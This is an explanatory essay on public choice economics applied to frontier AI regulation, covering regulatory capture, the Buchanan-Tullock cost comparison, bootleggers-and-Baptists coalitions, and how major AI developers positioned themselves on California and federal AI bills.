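# Public choice objections to government action against AI risk

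## Why does a right to act not settle whether government should act?

Public choice is the branch of economics that explains government by the incentives of voters, politicians, officials and lobbyists. Some writers have used it to argue against government regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Their main opponents are safety advocates, who campaign for rules against catastrophic risks from AI. The gravest of these is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

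Some objectors, including the policy researcher Dean Ball, think the danger is real and that a state has every right to stop one party from endangering another. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he wrote that free societies have "a legitimate interest in constraining the possibilities for catastrophic misuse" of new technologies, but he also called a centralised government regulator suboptimal on grounds of both practicality and political economy. Accepting the state's right to act is consistent with opposing such a regulator.

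1. Companies that build frontier AI may be imposing a grave risk on people who never agreed to bear it.
2. A state may use force to stop anyone from imposing a risk of that kind, so it may restrict AI.
3. A permission is not a recommendation. That the state may act leaves open whether it should.
4. Actual legislators and officials would write and enforce the restrictions, and they respond to incentives such as re-election, budgets, careers and pressure from organised groups.
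5. So government action is wise only if the government a country really has would improve on what happens without it.

The first two steps are common ground here. People accept the same principle in small cases. For example, a commenter in the online discussion *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* pointed out that people are allowed to grab an attacker's arm before the punch lands.

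Step 3 is much older than AI. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that only harm to others can justify interference by society, but warned that such harm does not always justify it. Whoever wins a competitive examination harms the losers, and nobody wants the law to prevent that. Trade was a closer parallel. Mill thought society had the authority to restrict it because selling goods affects other people. Where such restrictions are wrong, he wrote, they are wrong "solely because they do not really produce the results" that their makers want. Mill also thought governments more likely to abuse their power to prevent crimes than their power to punish them, since almost any freedom makes some crime easier. That worry is unusually strong for AI, because nobody can punish a company after an extinction, so the law has to come first. Another commenter in the *Apocalypse insurance* discussion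 had the same fear about charging AI companies for harm they have not yet done, because lawmakers would need wide discretion to set the charge and could use it against harmless activities.

Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1883) that government interference is not necessarily expedient wherever private enterprise falls short. He thought private enterprise could fall short even in a community of alert and well-informed people, so interference might be a normal part of economic life rather than a stopgap. But governments can use new powers corruptly. Influential manufacturers, landlords or workers will press for favours, central departments will have too much to supervise, businesses will evade the rules, and officials have less to gain from hard work than owners do. Sidgwick acknowledged that the hired managers of large companies have this last weakness too,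 and he expected political progress to reduce most of these drawbacks. He was more pessimistic about tariffs. In a passage from the 1901 edition, reprinted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2024), he doubted that actual governments were "wise and strong enough" to keep protection within due limits, given the pressure to extend it after the first grant. Introducing a tariff could therefore be a mistake even if it might do good in a particular case.

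None of this shows that governments should leave AI alone. Step 5 is a test, and someone who thinks her government would pass it could accept all five steps and still favour very strict regulation. The objectors also need the empirical claim that governments like ours would fail the test.

### Market failure and government failure

The case for regulating AI usually starts from an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose a company sells access to a model that can guide an amateur through making a chemical weapon. The company and its customers gain from the sale, and strangers bear the risk. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, lists the ability to give such guidance among the dangerous capabilities future models could have.

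A public good is a benefit that its provider cannot withhold from people who do not pay, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Published research on keeping AI systems under human control is an example. Every developer can use it, including rivals of the one that paid for it, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to fund it.

Externalities and public goods are two standard causes of market failure, in which private incentives lead to a worse result than society could achieve. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a Noema magazine essay about legal liability, gives an AI example in which, past a certain point, extra harm makes no difference to the company that causes it. To use invented figures, a company worth $50 billion loses $50 billion whether its model does $50 billion of damage or $5 trillion, so it has no financial reason to spend money on making the larger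 accident less likely than the smaller one.

Government failure, the counterpart of market failure, occurs when state action leaves society worse off than a feasible alternative, including doing nothing. James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, considers AI licensing a likely example. A licence takes money and time to obtain, which large companies can spare more easily than small ones, so in *Rules for Robots* (2023) Broughel expects licensing to reduce competition, especially from start-ups and open-source projects. He uses a looser definition of government failure, which includes any market inefficiency that government causes. Under the stricter definition above, a licensing law that shut out some small firms but also prevented a disaster would be a success.

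Anderljung and colleagues argue that government intervention will be needed because self-regulation is unlikely to give enough protection. A public choice economist can agree with them about self-regulation and still deny that government should therefore intervene.

### The same people in both places

The founding text of public choice is *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. They noticed that economists described buyers and sellers as pursuing their own ends, while political theorists mostly described the same people as seeking the public interest when they voted or governed. Hardly anyone had explained why a person should "shift his psychological and moral gears" between the shop and the polling station. Buchanan and Tullock started from the simpler assumption that people act on the same overall scale of values in both places. The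 foreword to Buchanan's *Politics as Public Choice* makes the point briefly, saying that people are the same in government, though they may face different constraints there.

This rule has a methodological justification that does not depend on a low opinion of politicians. If an analyst compares a market of selfish traders with a government of selfless officials and the government does better, she cannot tell whether the institution or the officials' better motives produced the result. Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan made this argument in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules* (1985), and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to assume different motives in different settings.

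Public choice assumes less self-interest than its reputation suggests. Buchanan and Tullock wrote that the individual in their theory "may be egoist or altruist or any combination thereof"; the theory requires only that people want different things. A regulator can care sincerely about preventing a catastrophe and also care about her agency's budget. Buchanan and Tullock also conceded that people sometimes behave differently when they enter politics, and they expected their model to predict less well there than in markets. Public choice therefore gives grounds for suspicion about an AI regulator, but evidence is needed to judge whether a particular regulator deserves it.

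Public choice reasoning gives equal grounds for suspicion of AI companies. By its logic, a company's published safety pledge is no more a reason for trust than an official's good intentions are. Safety advocates already apply this reasoning to the companies. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety." Buchanan would presumably have agreed, but also questioned whether the senators could be trusted.

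### Three costs to compare

Buchanan and Tullock also gave step 5 a more exact form. They imagined one person estimating, for any activity, the costs she would bear under three arrangements:

- *a*, if everybody acts alone. For AI, this is her share of the risk when each developer does as it likes.
- *b*, if people make voluntary agreements, for instance when developers bind one another to safety standards.
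- *g*, if government decides.

The costs are either external costs, which other people's choices impose on her, or decision-making costs, which are the time and trouble of reaching agreement. Under *a* there are only external costs. Under *b* the main cost is bargaining, and she need not fear a decision that harms her, because nobody has to sign an agreement against her own interest. Under *g* a majority can outvote her and make a decision that harms her, unless the rule is unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock counted the harm from such decisions as an external cost like any other, and thought economists had overlooked it.

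She should then want government to take over only if *g* is lower than both *a* and *b*. An externality makes *a* greater than zero, but does not by itself make *g* less than *a*. They therefore conclude that external effects are "neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition" for collective action. External effects are not necessary because government may be cheaper. For example, people without a police force would organise private patrols, at greater expense.

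The scheme is compatible with AI regulation. Frontier AI puts everyone alive at risk, and no developer could practically negotiate a voluntary agreement with all of them. Buchanan and Tullock assigned activities of that sort to government, with traffic lights as their example, but only if bad collective decisions would do little damage. A badly written AI law could do much more damage than a badly placed traffic light, which weakens the analogy. In that chapter they also assumed that society would choose the most efficient voting rule available, so *g* for the present US Congress is probably higher than their figure.

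### What government might do

"Regulation" covers measures of very different strength. For the sale of poisons, Mill accepted compulsory warning labels and a register of buyers, but he rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because it would make honest uses expensive and sometimes impossible. The disputed measures for frontier AI also range from mild to severe.

| Measure | What it means for a developer | What officials must be able to do |
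|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report what its models can do and how it manages the risks | Read the reports and notice omissions |
| Audit | Let outsiders check its practices against its claims | Pick or approve competent auditors |
| Testing before release | Have each new model examined for dangerous abilities | Decide which tests matter |
| Licensing | Obtain approval before releasing a model, or even before training it | Judge each application on time |
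| Power to block | Withhold or withdraw a model on official orders | Recognise a dangerous model and act fast |
| Pause | Stop building more capable models | Detect anyone who carries on |

The order in the table is rough. Some people would call licensing stronger than a bare power to block, because licensing keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, while a power to block lets it go on sale unless they object. Anderljung and colleagues discussed measures from disclosure up to licensing in 2023. By December 2026, three bills in the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Bernie Sanders had also called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Broughel wants policymakers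 to first consider options milder than any in the table: doing nothing, repealing existing rules, or relying on private codes and current law.

A severe measure does not always require more of officials than a mild one. In *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a discussion of an economist's case for a hands-off approach, one commenter agreed that regulation would probably go badly and therefore preferred an international pause, which requires less technical competence from government. That is a fair point about technical competence, but a pause would still require rival states to reach an agreement and catch cheats, and governments are not obviously better at that. Still, the comment shows that distrust of regulators can lead people to support a pause rather than laissez-faire.

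### Useless, costly or dangerous

Objectors to these measures reach three different conclusions, often within one paragraph, and some notation helps distinguish them. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without a given measure, *q* the probability with it, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* all other harm from the measure, such as delayed medicines or weaker competition. The measure is worth having when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*.

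Critics who call the measure useless are claiming that *q* equals *p*, perhaps because companies evade it or because it deals with the wrong danger. The left side is then zero, so any cost is a reason against the measure. Critics who call it too costly accept that *q* is lower than *p* but claim that *C* outweighs the gain. Anderljung and colleagues list overregulation and stifled innovation as risks of their own proposal. Others claim that *q* is higher than *p*, so the measure makes a catastrophe more likely. Maxwell Tabarrok made this argument about government involvement generally in *AI regulation is unsafe* (2024).

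The size of the possible loss, *L*, affects these claims differently. A larger *L* weakens the objection that a measure costs too much, and can defeat it, because even a small reduction in risk is then worth a great deal. It doesn't affect the objection that the measure is useless. If the measure raises the risk, a larger *L* strengthens the case against it, so someone who takes extinction very seriously may still oppose a safety law.

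The claims also need different evidence. Proof that a licensing law drove small developers out of business would support the complaint about cost. It would support Tabarrok's claim only if having fewer developers made AI more dangerous, which is uncertain. A handful of companies might race each other less, or they might escape scrutiny more easily.

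## How do regulated companies come to shape their regulator?

Regulatory capture is industry influence that shifts rules or their enforcement away from the public interest. Captured rules may be too strict on rivals, which protects established companies from competition, or too weak on everyone. Rules that shut out rivals support the complaint that regulating AI costs too much, while weak rules support the complaint that it is useless.

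### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

Suppose a rule raises prices so that 100 million households pay three companies an extra $300 million a year. Each household loses $3 a year, too little to justify the time it would take to find out that the rule exists. Each company gains $100 million a year, enough to pay for a large lobbying effort to keep the rule.

The American economist Mancur Olson set out the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Members of a group are tempted to let others pay for a political campaign, just as companies are tempted to let others pay for shared safety research, and the temptation grows with the size of the group. Small groups organise more easily because one member's share of the benefit may be worth the whole cost of the campaign, and because everyone can see who isn't contributing. Large groups organise mainly when they can offer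 members something extra, such as insurance or a licence to practise.

Frontier AI is close to Olson's worst case. A handful of companies build it, and everyone alive would bear a catastrophe. Each person's loss would be enormous rather than a few dollars, but this adds less incentive to lobby than one might expect, because one more letter to a senator barely alters the chance of a catastrophe.

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. According to ProMarket (2021), the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, he took from Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers organise best. The state can offer industries its power to coerce, since even the largest company cannot tax people or forbid a competitor to trade. Stigler listed four things industries ask for: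 subsidies, control over new entrants, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing.

Subsidies are the most obvious thing for an industry to request, but other benefits often serve it better. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year, and by Stigler's figures the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But new refiners would have entered to claim a share of the cash, whereas quotas kept the gain among existing ones. Stigler hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

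On the supply side, people cannot vote on every question, so they give their representatives wide discretion. Representatives need campaign money and, as ProMarket notes, may want a job after politics. Stigler concluded that as a rule an industry acquires its regulation, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. His article is now almost synonymous with regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it.

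Stigler thought that small firms have more influence in a regulated industry than in an open market, because politicians consider the number of firms as well as their sales. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%.

### The airline regulator that Congress abolished

The Civil Aeronautics Board was one of Stigler's best examples. Congress created it in 1938, and it decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. Stigler reported that by 1971 it had not let any new airline start up on the main long-distance routes. On flights within California and Texas, which the Board did not regulate, local airlines charged roughly half as much for similar distances.

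The airlines eventually lost the Board's protection. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Board in 1975, when inflation had made cheap fares a popular cause. In 1977 President Carter appointed as chairman Alfred Kahn, an economist who wanted competition, and Kahn began to loosen the rules. Most of the big airlines opposed the change, with United the main exception. Congress still passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and the Board gave up its powers in stages and closed at the end of 1984.

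The Board's history is mixed evidence for the case against regulation. Capture lasted for about forty years, during which passengers overpaid for air travel. But a compact and well-organised industry could not save its regulator once politicians saw votes in abolishing it, and Stigler's theory in its simple form does not explain that. Part of the explanation may be that the airlines had less to defend than it seemed. With fares fixed, they competed by adding flights and flew with many empty seats, so much of what passengers overpaid never became profit.

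Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, had already amended the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). Peltzman's politician wants support from both the industry and the voters. Call the regulated price *r* and the industry's profit π(*r*). Political support *M* falls as *r* rises, because voters dislike paying more, and rises with profit, because a grateful industry helps its friends. The politician does best at the price where

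*M*ᵣ + *M*π × π′(*r*) = 0

Here *M*ᵣ is the change in support from a slightly higher price, *M*π is the change in support from slightly higher profit, and π′(*r*) is the extra profit from a slightly higher price. Since *M*ᵣ is negative and *M*π is positive, π′(*r*) must be positive. The industry would therefore earn more if the price rose, which means the politician has set the price below the monopoly level that the industry would choose. A small cut from the monopoly price costs the industry almost nothing and pleases voters, so the politician always gains by making one.

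In Peltzman's version, the degree of capture therefore depends on what voters notice. The same reasoning should apply to AI companies. They can expect to get most of what they want on technical details that voters don't follow, and much less on election issues.

### What only the company knows

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added the regulator's ignorance to the theory in a 1991 article, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. Their model has a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm knows something about itself that the legislature does not, such as its production costs. The agency sometimes finds proof of this information, which it can pass on to the legislature or hide, but cannot forge.

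Let *G* be what the firm gains if the agency conceals a fact from the legislature. The firm will offer favours costing up to *G*, but these are worth less to the official than they cost the firm. A future job that costs the firm $1 million might be worth only $300,000 to the official who hopes for it. If *k* is the official's value as a fraction of the firm's cost, the legislature can prevent the deal by rewarding the agency with at least *k* × *G* for an honest report. It can also reduce *k*, such as by banning officials from later working for firms they supervised, or reduce *G* by writing rules under which the concealed fact is worth less to the firm. Laffont and Tirole showed that a sensible legislature will do some of the last, accepting a cruder rule because it makes the agency's silence less valuable.

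For AI, the hidden fact might be that a model did badly on a test for dangerous abilities. To use invented figures, if releasing the model is worth $1 billion to the company and *k* is only 0.01, silence is worth $10 million to the officials involved, far more than any civil service bonus.

A company's knowledge can influence its regulator even when nobody is corrupt. Ball thinks capture often arises through ordinary contact between regulators and firms, especially in technical fields, where regulators find it hard not to defer to people who know more than they do.

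One way companies can try to influence a regulator is through the public comments that US agencies usually have to invite before they make a rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses offered less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But a company's most valuable information is usually unpublished, so it would not appear among the citations, and the company can share it with the regulator in a private meeting.

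### Who can afford a rule?

A company may support a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a safety law costs each AI company it covers $10 million a year. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue, first for a law that covers every company and then for one that exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Law covers everyone | Law exempts companies below $500 million |
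|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0 |
| $400 million | 2.5% | 0 |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the smallest company makes a 10% profit, the law that covers everyone turns its $5 million profit into a $5 million loss, and it will probably close. The largest company can easily absorb the same $10 million cost, but it has a financial reason to lobby for the law only if it gains more than that in return. Suppose half the small company's customers, who spend $25 million a year, move to the large company, which keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar. The large company then gains $10 million and only breaks even. Lobbying makes sense only if the law would remove several rivals of this kind, or one that was going to grow into a serious threat.

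The exemption removes that motive where start-ups are concerned. The heaviest burden now falls on a company just over the revenue threshold. Growing from $499 million to $501 million adds $2 million in revenue and $10 million in costs, so the owners might prefer to stay small or sell to a giant, which would suit the giant very well. The exemption also reduces safety if a company with little revenue can build a dangerous model. Some AI laws already include revenue exemptions.

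Safety rules in other industries have hurt small companies more than large ones, as the first version of the law would. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two of Peltzman's examples. Established drug companies can bear the expense of proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a medicine is safe and works far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which Congress meant to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman argued that a rule can have these effects and still be good for health or safety on balance.

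Published estimates of how much safety testing would add to the cost of a frontier model are scarce, and the nearest one is for a different duty. *Position* (2025) proposes making frontier developers release small "analog" models, on which researchers can work out safety methods that might transfer to the large ones. It estimates that this would cost 0.2% as much as training a frontier model, after doubling the computing cost to allow for staff. For a training run of $1 billion, that would be $2 million. Thorough tests of the large model itself could easily cost more, particularly if they need scarce experts in biology or computer security.

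Waiting for test results and coordinating with whoever judges them may burden developers more than paying for the tests, though. Stigler cited Robert Gerwig's finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state, because of the administrative costs of federal price reviews, including delay. Waiting is probably more expensive in AI. Ball expects any costly AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, the price of matching a new model falls by about 44% during a three-month review. A company that expects $1 billion a year from the model also forgoes about $83 million for each month it waits, many times the estimate for an analog model.

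I find this objection persuasive about cost, but it weakens the suspicion that the largest companies secretly want such reviews, because they have the most revenue to lose from a delay. A start-up with a year's cash may still suffer more, since a three-month delay could bankrupt it.

### What AI companies have wanted from government

The most detailed study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), is based on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers count something as capture only if industry influence leads to a policy against the public interest, so neither lobbying nor bad policy is enough alone. They listed 15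 mechanisms of influence, asked which ones mattered in AI policy, and reported counts for ten of them.

| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and meet policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who then influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release them selectively | 9 |
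| Status | Benefit from the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns or offer perks | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stall the rule-making process | 1 |
| Information overload | Swamp officials with material | 1 |
| Private threats | Warn officials of lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

The other five mechanisms are the revolving door between government and industry, shared group identity, personal networks, public relations, and influence over private auditors and standard-setters. The counts are the number of interviews in which a mechanism was treated as important, not how often companies use it. Quiet methods such as threats would be hard for outsiders to see.

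Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it. One said that developers did not yet have enough business to protect, which was more convincing in early 2024 than it is now. The other thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against saying that it has while the debates continue.

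A former congressional staffer described how rules could be both weak and anticompetitive. A large company might ask the government to turn its existing practices into law. Its competitors would then have to spend money to catch up, but the company itself, which has the most powerful models, would have nothing new to do and would be no safer.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, worked from news reports instead. They developed a list of 27 capture mechanisms over ten months of weekly meetings, then looked for them in 100 articles. Experts in the group had collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Two people read each article, and the team recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms, with none in 11 articles.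 The most common arguments they found in support of capture were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16% of articles, and that it is red tape, in 15%.

These numbers are rough. Before discussing their differences, the two readers listed exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and no mechanisms in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the experts collected but in 3% of the Reuters ones, so its apparent frequency depends heavily on who picks the articles. The list also includes hyping technology and disregarding existing laws, which may be bad behaviour without changing any rule. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how far capture occurs. Still, none of the recurring arguments they describe is for tougher binding rules.

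Safety work can serve the same purpose as lobbying. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use privacy tools, evaluations and alignment techniques to exert legal influence. For example, a company might train on synthetic data partly to put its data handling outside the scope of privacy law.

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, is more worried about what happens once safety rules exist. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for it, and describes the harms and injustices that captured rules would probably cause. The paper also complains that few writers have warned about this and criticises several proposed remedies. Its argument is about what could happen, so it is compatible with the finding that companies have so far mostly wanted fewer rules.

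### Capture by teachers, doctors and lawyers

Ball is more worried about capture by other industries than by technology companies. He writes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, but that AI threatens the income of many groups with more political experience, including schools, the healthcare industry, lawyers, financial firms and the media. A central AI regulator would give all of them a single place to apply pressure. They might ask, for instance, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball cites a Nevada Senate bill as an example.

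Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* gives a hypothetical example, written during the debate over SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. California sets up an agency to prevent AI catastrophes, but none seems imminent. Meanwhile, parents start to teach their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' union complains to legislators. The agency has no authority over education, but it does regulate the models parents are using. Under pressure, and with a budget to protect, its staff re-examine the developer's safety paperwork and decide that the assurances are inadequate. They demand records or encourage a lawsuit. The grateful legislators give the agency more staff and wider powers.

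The story is hypothetical, but Stigler had found something similar in evidence from the 1930s, when railways were losing freight to lorries. Texas and Louisiana limited a lorry to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the states, weight limits were higher where farmers owned more lorries, where roads were better, and where the average rail journey was long enough that lorries posed little threat to the railways. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled lorries and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Good roads are a legitimate reason to allow heavier vehicles, but the length of rail journeys has no obvious connection with safety.

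Olson's theory also supports Ball on this point. Doctors and lawyers are large groups, but unlike the potential victims of an AI catastrophe, they already have associations and licences that keep them organised.

It is less clear that an AI safety agency would make things worse. The teachers' union could lobby the legislature directly, and Ball himself expects these fights whatever form regulation takes. One reader replied to his post that without an agency, politicians would respond to the first AI scandal by passing a broader and worse law. Ball's case is strongest against an agency with vague powers over everything a model does. An agency that could act only on tests of whether a model helps with, say, biological weapons would have little to offer a teachers' union. If the professions did capture a regulator, the public would get stricter rules but probably no protection from catastrophe,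 since a rule against AI tutors doesn't reduce the risk from weapons.

### Weak rules now, protective rules later

The evidence so far suggests that regulatory capture in frontier AI leads to weak rules or none. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared this outcome, and the arguments Birhane and colleagues found in the press all favour lighter regulation. Even Ball, who opposes a central regulator, does not think technology companies usually seek protection from competitors. But the evidence is thin. It consists largely of opinions and news reports from 2023 to early 2025, and nobody has compared a finished AI rule with what the public interest required.

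In the older cases, by contrast, the rules tended to protect incumbents, but the Civil Aeronautics Board could refuse to let a new company into the market, a power that most AI proposals would not create. A law that only makes developers publish their safety practices gives incumbents little to capture except its wording and enforcement, both of which they would want to keep mild. Under a licensing system, however, companies that had fought against a licence would have a reason to defend it once they held one and their challengers did not, much as most of the big airlines defended the Board in the 1970s.

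## Do AI safety campaigners and AI companies form a bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition?

AI companies have mostly lobbied for weaker rules, but some of their leaders have publicly asked for regulation for much the same reasons as safety advocates. Critics often explain this with the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, which the American economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983. It describes a coalition in which one group wants a rule for moral reasons and another profits from it.

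### Closing the liquor shops on Sunday

The name comes from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought the sales were wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws removed their legal competition for one day a week. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians an argument they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers could quietly give the politicians money.

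A ban on Sunday alcohol sales closes shops, but it doesn't stop everyone from drinking. Suppose the shops in a county normally sell 1,000 bottles on a Sunday, and after the ban 300 customers each buy a bottle from a bootlegger instead. Sunday sales fall by 700 bottles, which pleases the Baptists, and the bootleggers gain 300 sales. Punishing buyers as well might please the Baptists more, but it would ruin the bootleggers' trade, so bootleggers care a great deal about how the law is worded.

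The same thing happened with American air pollution law. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that new coal-fired power stations in effect had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes how environmental groups and the producers of high-sulphur eastern coal both supported this requirement. It protected eastern mines from competition with cleaner western coal. It also made new power stations more expensive, which gave electricity companies a reason to keep dirty old ones running.

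Yandle's theory requires only that somebody profits from the rule, so it can hold even if both the Baptists and the bootleggers are sincere. When he applied it to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, he wrote that the call for regulation by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "may well be altruistic—who can know?" Showing that an executive is sincere therefore doesn't refute the theory. The danger may also be real and the rule a good one even if the executive would profit, just as people in the liquor example bought 700 fewer bottles even though the bootleggers gained.

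### From Altman's testimony to a general theory

In May 2023 Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the United States or world leaders should create an agency that could license AI systems and "take that license away". Executives at other companies soon made similar statements. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, compared an AI licence to a driving licence, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was too important not to regulate.

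The investor Marc Andreessen replied that June with an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who truly believed AI to be dangerous, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software. He also suspected that some apparent Baptists were paid to raise the alarm. He argued that in such alliances the bootleggers usually win, and gave the example of the Dodd-Frank reforms, which he said did the largest banks little harm. Andreessen had money at stake as well, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups.

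Yandle himself expected AI regulation to consist of endless meetings between companies, officials and campaign groups, and saw the European Union's AI Office as an early example. He was particularly suspicious of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, because they would let companies learn what their competitors were developing. He thought the likely result was "cartel-like behavior" and fewer radically new products. Traditional rules worried him less in this respect, since a company can obey a rule without cooperating with its rivals.

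The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, later gave a fuller account of why AI companies might want regulation. It estimates that the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80% since 2023, and cites research finding that five or six companies take turns in the lead with another ten close behind. Companies facing this much competition may look to the state for protection. Safety advocates, whom R Street considers mostly sincere, make protection easier to get by persuading poorly informed lawmakers that the danger is urgent. A company can then ask for rules that hurt its rivals without looking selfish.

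This establishes a motive and an opportunity, but R Street names no bill that a leading AI company supported in order to burden its rivals. It also says companies may get involved in politics because they expect something worse if they stay out. A company with that motive wants the mildest law it can get, while a bootlegger wants a strict one, at least for others.

### What the companies did about actual bills

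If the theory explains AI regulation, leading companies should join the campaigners in supporting strict bills that burden their rivals more than themselves. If the companies are simply lobbying against regulation, they should oppose the strict bills and try to weaken the rest. The table gives the positions of four large developers on two California safety bills and on the 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI.

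| Measure | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024), safety duties for the costliest models | Opposed unless amended | Raised concerns | Opposed | Asked for changes, then stayed neutral |
| SB 53 (2025), disclosure of safety practices | Did not back it | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed | Opposed | Supported |
| Federal pre-emption of state AI laws (2025) | Supported | Supported | Supported | Opposed |

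The dispute over SB 1047 fits the pattern of ordinary industry lobbying against regulation. The advocacy group Encode and other campaigners sponsored the bill, and three of the four companies objected to it. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, endorsed it and was the clearest exception among AI executives. Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain.

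OpenAI's record fits poorly with Andreessen's theory. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for licences in 2023, but the company went on to oppose both California bills, and in Europe it was one of several companies that lobbied to weaken the part of the AI Act that covered their models. A defender of the theory could reply that OpenAI wanted a national licence, with standards it would help to write, and not a state law. But OpenAI would then have had good reason to campaign for a national licence. Instead it put its effort into pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones, without insisting on strong federal rules in exchange. Altman may have been sincere in 2023, though he also risked little by asking for regulation when no bill was close to passing.

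SB 53 is a better candidate for such a coalition. Encode co-sponsored it, and Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back it, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Anthropic already published its safety practices, so the law required little new of it. But Google and OpenAI published theirs too, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue were exempt from the duty to publish. Campaigners and a company supported the same text, as Yandle would predict, but it is hard to see which rival the law was supposed to hurt.

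In 2026 the companies divided again, over a Massachusetts Senate proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with other big technology firms about it. Frequent evaluations would cost much more than publishing a document, so this bill could burden a weak competitor. But Google and OpenAI could afford evaluators as easily as Anthropic could. If such a law were meant to protect large incumbents, all three should have been on the same side.

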